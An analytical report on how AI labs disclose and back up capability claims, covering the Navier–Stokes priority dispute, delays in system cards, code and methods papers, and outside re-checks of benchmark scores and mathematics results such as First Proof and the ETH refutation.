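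The two sides disagree about what happened next. OpenAI wrote that it contacted the pair because it thought they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Bubeck has confirmed sending Alpöge a text that offered the pair "all the academic accolades". He later said he was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved the Euler problem instead.

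Buckmaster described two offers. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and credit OpenAI's model for it. He said Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denied ever trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He said he had only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, and that he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic because Alpöge and Buckmaster had used internal Anthropic models.

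Buckmaster refused both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead. He said the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which he took as a threat. Bubeck apologised for the wording but said he had meant that unfounded accusations were risky. TNW noted that no one had independently tested either account of these private conversations.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published three papers with Lean proofs just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, calling it "AI slop" and saying they had rushed it out under outside pressure. OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours after the papers appeared. According to TNW, it described the proof on a press call before publishing it, so journalists briefly had a claim that nobody could check.

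OpenAI's own write-up supports Buckmaster on one point, the amount of human guidance. Bubeck had written that the model needed "very little human input", but the write-up describes staff guiding the agents repeatedly, much as Buckmaster said he had learned on the calls. Bubeck answered that nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both accounts could be true, since people can steer a search without understanding the proof.

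The most serious question is whether OpenAI's model benefited from the unpublished work of the pair, who had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked on the call whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, and said he got no answer. At first he stressed that he wasn't accusing anyone. After reading that OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, he asked publicly whether it was ethical "to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer".

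OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before publication. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model had run on secure computers without live web access. But OpenAI couldn't rule out that the pair's work had influenced the model through training. Axios reported that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

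The similarity between the proofs doesn't settle the question either. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to break the equations with a smooth force. But the official problem statement includes the smooth-force version, and OpenAI had assigned it to some of its agents. Both groups could also read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof resembled another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had found but not published. He still credited the company with "straight coming clean" about the data.

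In a post quoted at length in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026), Terence Tao wrote that even a rumour could now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project had reached its potential. He worried that researchers might respond to the episode by no longer sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. In a longer extract in Willison (2026), Tao also worried that AI companies were using up good open problems faster than mathematicians could replace them.

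Tao gave another example from the same fortnight. On 31 August the mathematician Stadlmann posted a paper that lowered a bound on the gaps between prime numbers from 246 to 240. By 4 September, Tao wrote, several AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements on social media. These two cases give mathematicians a reason to become secretive, though they don't prove that mathematicians will.

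### How much of this is competition?

Competition clearly affected when OpenAI started and how it dealt with Alpöge. Wright quoted an X user who thought the company wanted a headline "before someone else got credit". But OpenAI also offered to let the pair publish first, and there was hardly any gap between announcing the proof and disclosing it that the company could have exploited.

Buckmaster and Alpöge suffered most from a delay, and they had tried to do what critics of the labs recommend. They kept quiet for 16 days after the Lean check so that they could publish a readable paper with the claim. A short announcement on 22 August would have established their priority and perhaps stopped the rumour. It might also have shown OpenAI where to look, although a hash commitment could have fixed the date without revealing anything. Early announcements can therefore protect a small team from a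 rival with far more computing power, as well as help big companies.

Outsiders can't observe a lab's motives, which are usually mixed, but they can check whether the lab accepts the limits that go with its stated reason. A lab that is worried about attackers can set a deadline for publishing the details, as Anthropic did. One that wants to give early notice can say when the documents will come out. One that wants to protect trade secrets can show them to an auditor. When a lab does none of these things, competition becomes the more likely explanation.

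The question about Codex is well suited to an independent audit. OpenAI can't publish its customers' data to defend itself, and few people will trust its account of what was in the training set. TNW listed the facts that would help answer the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. An auditor could examine all of these in confidence and publish only the answer.

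## How long the gaps last

Labs publish the evidence anywhere from the day of the claim to more than a year later, depending largely on the type of evidence. In the cases below, system cards came out within about six weeks, if they came out at all, while code and full accounts of methods took many months. If the evidence was still unpublished on 5 December 2026, the lag is measured to that date.

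| What the public waited for | Case | Launch or claim | Later event | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| System card | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| System card | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No card |
| System card | xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Between 17 July and 20 August 2025 | 8 to 42 |
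| System card | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
| System card | xAI's Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| System card | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| System card | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| System card | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Access to the model | OpenAI's ten mathematics results | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 33 |
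| Access to the model | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September 2026 | No confirmed date | At least 88 |
| Code | Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 | 8 May 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 187 |
| Methods paper | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof | 25 July 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 475 |

An average of the whole table would be meaningless, because adding a few more same-day system cards would lower it without making AlphaProof's methods available any sooner. OpenAI's 15-day wait before publishing its September proofs would belong in a separate group for artefacts.

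### System cards

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, in *Introducing deep research* (2025), and Pro subscribers could use it the same day. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out 23 days later and states that the safety testing took place before the launch. If so, OpenAI presumably spent the 23 days writing up or approving results it already had.

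Google gave a similar explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card and that critics accused Google of breaking its promises to governments. Google published the card on 16 April. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager".

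The April version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was also incomplete. Google wrote in it that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 9 May Google had added those results, including the finding that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The public may therefore have waited as long as 45 days after the model's release to learn this. Google had already released a new version of the model on 6 May. The March version had been the latest for 42 days and had no card for the first 22.

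OpenAI never set a date for publishing a GPT-4.1 system card. It said the model outperformed some of its existing ones, particularly at programming, but a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT on 14 May, eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported. By then, developers had been able to use it for 30 days.

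Some of the safety results that a card would have included did reach the public around that time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests whether a model resists prompts designed to get around its safety rules. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o-mini both scored better. GPT-4.1 did much better on similar prompts written by people, scoring 0.96. The case shows a weakness in any count of late cards, because a lab can avoid being late by deciding that a model doesn't need a card.

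xAI's delay is harder to measure. Elon Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration, during which he called it "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI had still not published a card on 17 July, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The earliest card to survive, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), has a "last updated" date of 20 August. xAI could have put out a first version at any time in between.

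All three companies published a same-day card later in 2025. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the day it launched the product. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the model's launch. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on launch day, so that card can't have been late. These cards suggest that the labs could have avoided their earlier delays, though one per company is too few to show a trend.

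A card published on the same day as the announcement may still change within a week. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. Among other changes, it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. xAI corrected several scores in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the date on the first version, including those for self-harm and for MASK, a test of honesty.

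### Four possible lags for one card

The lag for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be 22, 45, 94 or minus 62 days, depending on which dates one uses.

The 22 days are counted from the first public version to the first card. Google updates its cards by replacing the old file, and the cover of this card's official copy later showed only the date of the May update, which would give 45 days. Google DeepMind's index dates the card 27 June, which would give 94 days. A copy of the card on another website still shows the original date.

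The starting date is just as debatable. Google called the March version "experimental", and Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 17 June 2025 as the finished product's release date. If the count starts then, the card was 62 days early. That count is generous, since people could use the model from March and Google was already advertising its benchmark scores.

Almost all the dates in Google DeepMind's index are update dates, so nobody can calculate Google's lags from the index alone. Labs could easily fix this by keeping the first publication date on each card, as OpenAI does with its change log for GPT-6 Astra.

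### Access, code and methods

Outsiders waited 33 days to try Astra after OpenAI announced its ten mathematics results, and the release was limited at first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so they could deal with vulnerabilities in their systems. OpenAI said that ChatGPT subscribers would get it "over the coming days", so most mathematicians waited somewhat longer than 33 days.

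This wait matters because the results were cheap to produce. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, one of its other models. At a similar cost, a university department could try to repeat the work with the released version of Astra.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, was announced on 8 May 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the model in Nature the same day. That day, scientists could also use most of its capabilities through a free website for non-commercial research, but they couldn't run the program themselves or inspect its code.

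Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and asked repeatedly for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists protested in a letter to the journal that gathered more than 500 signatures within days. The developers then promised to release the model for academic use within six months. An update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* confirms that they did so, with little time to spare. The letter probably shortened the wait, although there is no way to know what the developers would have done without it.

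Google DeepMind quickly disclosed the results and limits of AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, but took far longer to disclose the method. In July 2024 the company announced that AlphaProof and a second program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Two experienced mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had marked the solutions under the contest's rules.

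The company's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), disclosed that people had translated the problems into formal language by hand and that some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. Readers could therefore judge the comparison with human contestants straight away. The post also outlined the training, in which AlphaProof practised on millions of problems and learned from each proof that Lean accepted.

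Researchers who wanted to build on the work needed much more detail, which they got when Nature published the methods paper (Nature Asia, 2025) 475 days later. By then another Olympiad had taken place and AI labs had announced better results, so the paper, though still useful to researchers, came too late to help anyone judge the state of the art.

### Evidence that has not appeared yet

The Navier–Stokes model is still unavailable, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can confirm. Leaving it out of the calculation until its lag has ended would make labs look faster than they are, because longer lags are more likely to be unfinished at the time of the count. Without this case, the only figure for access to a model would be 33 days, even though the wait for the Navier–Stokes model has already lasted more than twice as long.

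Treating the wait so far as the final lag causes the same bias. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method in 1958, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it, then drops it.

By 17 July 2025, when Fortune reported that Grok 4 had no system card, four launches were known to have had late or missing cards. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card after 22 days, and OpenAI published Deep Research's after 23. Grok 4 had gone 8 days without a card, and GPT-4.1 had gone 94, assuming OpenAI had kept to its decision not to publish one.

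On each day when a card appears, the analyst multiplies the previous share of models without a card by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of cards published that day and *n* is the number of models still under observation without a card.

| Days after launch | Event | Models still waiting just before (*n*) | Estimated share without a card afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Observation of Grok 4 ends | 4 | 100% |
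| 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro gets its card | 3 | 100% × (1 − 1/3) = 67% |
| 23 | Deep Research gets its card | 2 | 67% × (1 − 1/2) = 33% |
| 94 | Observation of GPT-4.1 ends | 1 | 33% |

If the analyst had dropped the two unfinished cases, she would have concluded that every model gets a card within 23 days. With the Kaplan–Meier method, she would have estimated that a third of models still had no card after 23 days.

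A better estimate became possible once xAI published its card for Grok 4. If Grok 4's lag is counted as 42 days, the longest it could have been, the share of the four launches still without a card falls to 75% on day 22, 50% on day 23 and 25% on day 42. The remaining launch is GPT-4.1. These launches were unusual, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to others.

The method also assumes that a model that drops out of observation has the same chance of getting a card as those that remain, which isn't true of GPT-4.1. If the analyst had stopped following GPT-4.1 on 15 April, when TechCrunch reported OpenAI's decision not to write a card for it, the estimated share without a card would have fallen to zero by day 23, as if OpenAI were about to publish one. When a lab announces that it will never disclose something, it is better to keep the case in the calculation and read the final share without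 a card as evidence withheld rather than delayed.

### Why the table can't give a typical lag

Five of the nine cards in the table were on time, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often labs publish cards on time. Three of the four late or missing cards are in the table because journalists wrote about them, and the fourth, for Deep Research, came up in one of those articles. Punctual cards rarely get that attention. Google DeepMind's index alone lists 53 model cards, and only two of those models are in the table. The five same-day cards aren't representative either, because they belong to prominent launches with dates that are easy to find.

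This selection probably makes labs look slower at publishing system cards than they are, but it may make them look faster at releasing code and methods. The lags for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaProof can be measured because Google DeepMind eventually published. Many labs never release the code or training methods of their leading models, and those gaps would be the longest if they were counted.

For a proper sample, a researcher would start from launches rather than from known delays. They would choose the labs and the period, then list every model launched in that period before looking up any cards. The list would have to include previews and minor models, because otherwise a lab could keep a model off it by choosing one of those labels. The researcher would also need fixed definitions of a launch and a card, archived copies to establish when each card first appeared, and a single cut-off date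 for models whose cards had not yet appeared. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of changes, would supply part of the list. To find claims about unreleased models, the researcher would need to search the labs' announcements separately.

### Two larger studies

Nobody appears to have done this for capability claims, but two studies have measured related delays in much larger samples.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at what developers report about the effects of their models on society. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with a model and 248 sources that appeared later, mostly from outsiders. They scored each one from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for a detailed one, in seven categories:

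- bias
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The paper counts 1,302 first-party results at release (87% of the total) and 191 later ones (13%). The 1,302 is exactly 186 reports multiplied by seven categories, so it must include every category in which a developer reported nothing. The 87% therefore doesn't show that developers publish nearly everything on time. The paper's counts of missing evaluations add up to 873, which leaves 429 cases in which the developer reported something at release, and some of those were only vague mentions.

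If all 191 later entries contain actual results, developers reported about 69% of their results when they released the model and 31% later. Even then, the comparison is rough because the later entries may include several results for one model in the same category. The bigger problem is that in two-thirds of the possible cases, developers released a model without reporting anything on the subject.

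OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large came between six months and a year and a half after release. Reuel and colleagues found that these later reports tended to be more thorough, but that people might already have chosen a model by the time the reports came out. One developer told them that companies often run such evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product or "if regulation forces us".

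The researchers describe the data on later reports as too sparse for more than preliminary observations. Their searches ended in October 2025, and 47 of the 186 models had come out that year, so some developers had had only a few months to add anything. The sample favours well-known models, and the scores measure how much detail developers gave, not how good the tests were. The figures can't be applied to capability claims, because a lab may publish its benchmark settings faster than its environmental impact.

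The second study, *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026), measured how long evaluations take to reach the scientific literature. It examined 1,845 publications from January 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some other standard. For each one, it counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to publication. The median was 474 days, or 15.6 months, and half of the publications fell between 284 and 721 days.

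Most of these models were no longer the latest of their kind by the time of publication. Gabashvili could identify a successor from the same line of models for 1,809 of the publications, and 1,648 of those (91.1%) came out after the successor did. The share rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. A reader who wants to know about the current model would have to guess how far the results still apply, though a successor doesn't make the findings wrong and may not be better at the task studied.

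The median of 474 days doesn't measure how long outsiders took to first check a model. A model may be independently tested in its first week and still be the subject of papers two years later. Some researchers deliberately choose an older model, for example to repeat an earlier experiment. The study also leaves out results that groups such as Epoch AI post on their own websites.

The sample has other limits. About 77% of the publications concern health, where research may move more slowly than in computer science. Gabashvili found most of the early papers through existing reviews and most of the recent ones through new searches, so part of the change over time could come from the method. Papers from 2023 had little chance to be late because many of the models they tested had just come out. The study also can't include evaluations that haven't been published yet, which is the same problem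 as leaving out unfinished system cards. However, the health papers in Gabashvili's sample had a median of 14.2 months, the same as in a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers.

Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. In 545 journal articles with usable dates, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, had a median delay of 218 days. In about three-quarters of the articles Gabashvili could check, the model already had a successor at submission. Faster journals would shorten the delay, but most of these evaluations would still have come out after the next model.

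## What happened when announced results were checked

Outsiders have had time to check many of the labs' biggest announcements and have seldom caught a lab reporting a result it didn't have. More often, the model had performed as claimed under the lab's own conditions, but the public couldn't get the same performance from the released version, or experts found the result less new than the lab had thought. The best-known cases are famous partly because people disputed them, so they can't show how often announcements fail in general.

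### Benchmark scores

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, four months before the public could use it. The company reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test how well a model solves unfamiliar problems, o3 scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had measured both ARC-AGI scores.

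OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, calling it its "most powerful reasoning model". Outside testers got much lower scores than those announced in December. Epoch AI measured about 10% on FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation got 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on its own benchmark. OpenAI told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the December one and had been tuned for use in products. Epoch suggested that its own figure might also be lower because OpenAI had used a stronger harness or more computing power, and because the two tests used different selections of problems.

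The December scores weren't false. OpenAI's own chart had included a lower FrontierMath score close to Epoch's, though it got little attention. But the ARC-AGI case suggests that independent testing isn't enough, because an outside body ran the original test and the public still got a weaker model than the one tested.

Meta's Llama 4 had a similar problem, but without the delay. Meta advertised second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, when it released the Maverick version in April 2025. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank, while the version people could download came 32nd. Meta denied reports that it had boosted its scores by testing an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts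 some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

Forlini focused mainly on the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. She compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. The most striking change was in the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up. It was 4.2% at first, 2% by 5:20 that afternoon and 4.2% again by the next evening. Some of the changes made rivals look worse. OpenAI lowered the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. Other changes helped rivals, and two Anthropic models gained between 1.5 and 1.9 points on a test of medical questions.

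OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. This is plausible for small revisions. A much larger gap, on ARC-AGI-3, was unrelated to the revisions. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Even the lower score beat every other public model, but only the higher one suggests that AI had mastered the test.

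| Model and test | Announced result | Other result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% | Model version; possibly harness, computing and problems |
| o3, ARC-AGI | 76% and 88% | 41% and 53% | Model version and effort |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Model version |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 63% | Harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again | Not disclosed |

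### Why one model can have several scores

Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. They often keep training until shortly before release, so the checkpoint they tested may not be the one customers get. If a lab never releases the checkpoint it tested, nobody outside the lab can repeat the test.

The harness affects how well a model can use its abilities. For example, in a puzzle that takes many moves, one harness might let the model keep notes and write small programs to test its guesses, while another makes it work from memory. Neither score is the "true" one. The standard harness is better for comparing models because every model gets the same tools, while a custom harness gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve.

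OpenAI's launch post carried a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the amount of computing the model may spend on each question. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the company first reported a score of 5.5% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and then 11.5%, apparently because the model was allowed more effort. It later told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it might go back to the lower score.

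Even with all of these fixed, a score varies by chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice and any test covers only a sample of possible questions. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a model that hallucinates on a share *p* of *n* questions, it is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

To compare two separate runs, one adds the two values of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* before taking the square root. Suppose OpenAI's hallucination test had 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between 4.2% and 2% would then be:

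√((0.042 × 0.958 + 0.02 × 0.98)/500) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

The observed change of 2.2 points is twice the standard error, so chance alone would produce a change at least this large about one time in 20. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, and a 2.2-point change would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The formula assumes that each run uses new questions. If OpenAI reran the same ones, the scores should have varied less.

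Nobody outside OpenAI can finish this calculation. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items. The hallucination rate of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a better clue. It also fell in the same revision, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and later went back up. When two models' rates move together like this, a change in the settings or the grading is more likely than chance.

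The published FrontierMath scores all match whole numbers of problems out of 41. Astra's 97.6% would be 40 problems, and Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% would be a drop from 36 to 32, so a change of about ten percentage points may reflect only four problems. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch, and that companies should explain what changed when they revise them.

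### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The companies had their models' answers marked in different ways.

Google worked with the Olympiad's organisers, and the official graders marked its model's answers. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. OpenAI hired its own judges instead. According to Alexander Wei, who led the work, three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and agreed on every final score. OpenAI announced its result just after the closing ceremony, and Google announced its own two days later.

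OpenAI arranged its own marking, but this mattered less than it might have because the company published its proofs, so any mathematician could read them and object. Two other companies went further and submitted answers that a computer could check. Scientific American reported that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five problems and ByteDance solved four, although people had to put the questions into a form the models could use, and the models needed days.

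The organisers' main reservation was that they couldn't validate the methods. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to past problems and some general hints, and that the model explored several ideas at once. The official graders could confirm that the proofs were right, but not how many drafts a model had written or whether anyone had helped it. In the Scientific American article, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compared picking the best of several attempts to letting several students work separately and then hand in only the strongest paper.

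Tests of public models at the time showed how much the harness around a model can affect its results. MathArena, a project that runs models on competition problems, gave the same exam to five leading models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Riehl, none produced a completely correct solution. Within days, however, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the problems when a harness made it repeatedly check and correct its drafts.

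There is no longer serious doubt that the Olympiad answers are correct. OpenAI was still citing its 35-point score in February 2026, without an official grade to support it.

### First Proof

That month OpenAI tried a harder test called First Proof, a set of ten research-level math questions. Mathematicians had already answered them but hadn't published the answers, so a model couldn't look them up. Entrants had a week, and the rules required the AI to supply all the mathematical ideas.

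OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems and shared its attempts on 14 February, saying it thought six were likely to be correct. Six days later, it withdrew its claim about one of the six, problem 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct and that several others were still under review.

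One error in six is a reasonable record for research mathematics written in a week, and OpenAI corrected it quickly. The correction was possible because OpenAI had published its attempts. If it had announced only that it had "solved six of ten", experts would have had nothing to examine.

The claim about autonomy has fared worse. OpenAI wrote that staff had sometimes told the model to retry promising strategies from earlier attempts, and had asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the researchers hadn't kept clear records of their exchanges with the model. OpenAI later added example prompts meant to simulate those exchanges. It also developed a method that it said would give similar results without the human help, but had tested it on only one proof. Without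 clear records of the original exchanges, nobody can now work out how much the staff contributed.

The organisers had also tried publicly available models. According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review. The models' confidence was therefore almost useless for judging whether a proof was correct.

Sceptics could also judge too quickly. On the day OpenAI posted its attempts at the First Proof problems, Howlett (2026) wrote in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was apparently "not about to replace mathematicians". By April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that models had solved over half of the problems, with varying levels of autonomy, and compared the result to finishing graduate school.

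### The October proofs and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues found that the company had also repaired 14 others by 10 October, which they considered normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

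These numbers are low, but four days is a short time to read hundreds of research papers, and more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof. Some results also depended on each other. One of the most important, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relied on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed, and an error in either would have undermined it. By contrast, the theorem about the Riemann zeta function had a nine-line formal statement built on a standard definition, so what Lean had checked was unlikely to differ from what OpenAI had announced. An outsider had already repeated the check.

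On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. A formula with *n* true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs about 2^(*cn*) steps. Computer scientists used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

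Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, explains what OpenAI's model found. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, its algorithm takes this many steps:

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. It eventually falls below any value of *c*, so the hypothesis fails.

Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker version of the result, in which log log *n* is squared. The squared version also shrinks to zero and is enough to refute the hypothesis. People still need to check the faster running time in the manuscript. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, who is outside OpenAI, examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker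 bound.

Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody will ever run the algorithm on a formula large enough to benefit. The proof is an important discovery about the limits of computing, but it has no practical use as it stands. Fortnow added that it gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

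The refutation now looks very secure. Anthropic published its own paper within two days of the announcement, although OpenAI's proof was already public by then. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote simpler versions, and Fortnow, who hadn't checked the proof himself, concluded that ETH was "toast". A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI had arranged for its proof to be examined by Ryan Williams and the two people who proposed the hypothesis, Impagliazzo and Paturi. The three don't appear to have published a verdict by early December, but because there are now other proofs, the result no longer depends on their verdict.

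In the same announcement, OpenAI also claimed a result in quantum field theory but withheld the supporting materials. Physicists therefore couldn't check it the way computer scientists had checked the ETH claim within 48 hours, so only the ETH claim deserved immediate confidence.

### Claims that a result is new

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed in a post that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that others had already published. The executive deleted the post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026).

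When OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture seven months later, it had already had Bloom and other mathematicians check the result, which spared it a second embarrassment. They confirmed that the result was new. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model had used existing tools in an unexpected area, and that Bloom thought people still played a vital role in improving the proof and working out its consequences.

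OpenAI's August release had a similar but milder problem. Experts told Scientific American (2026) that two of the proofs used earlier ideas without citing them. OpenAI said it would make small updates, and the mathematician Fournier-Facio said the company should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. The proofs remained correct, but OpenAI's claim that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade looked more doubtful.

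Poor writing makes it harder to judge how original a proof is, because a specialist has to find the new idea before deciding whether it is new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that the paper on parallel repetition introduced its most interesting ideas deep in the fourth section, as if they were obvious. He accepted that a Lean proof existed but wrote that it gave him no understanding.

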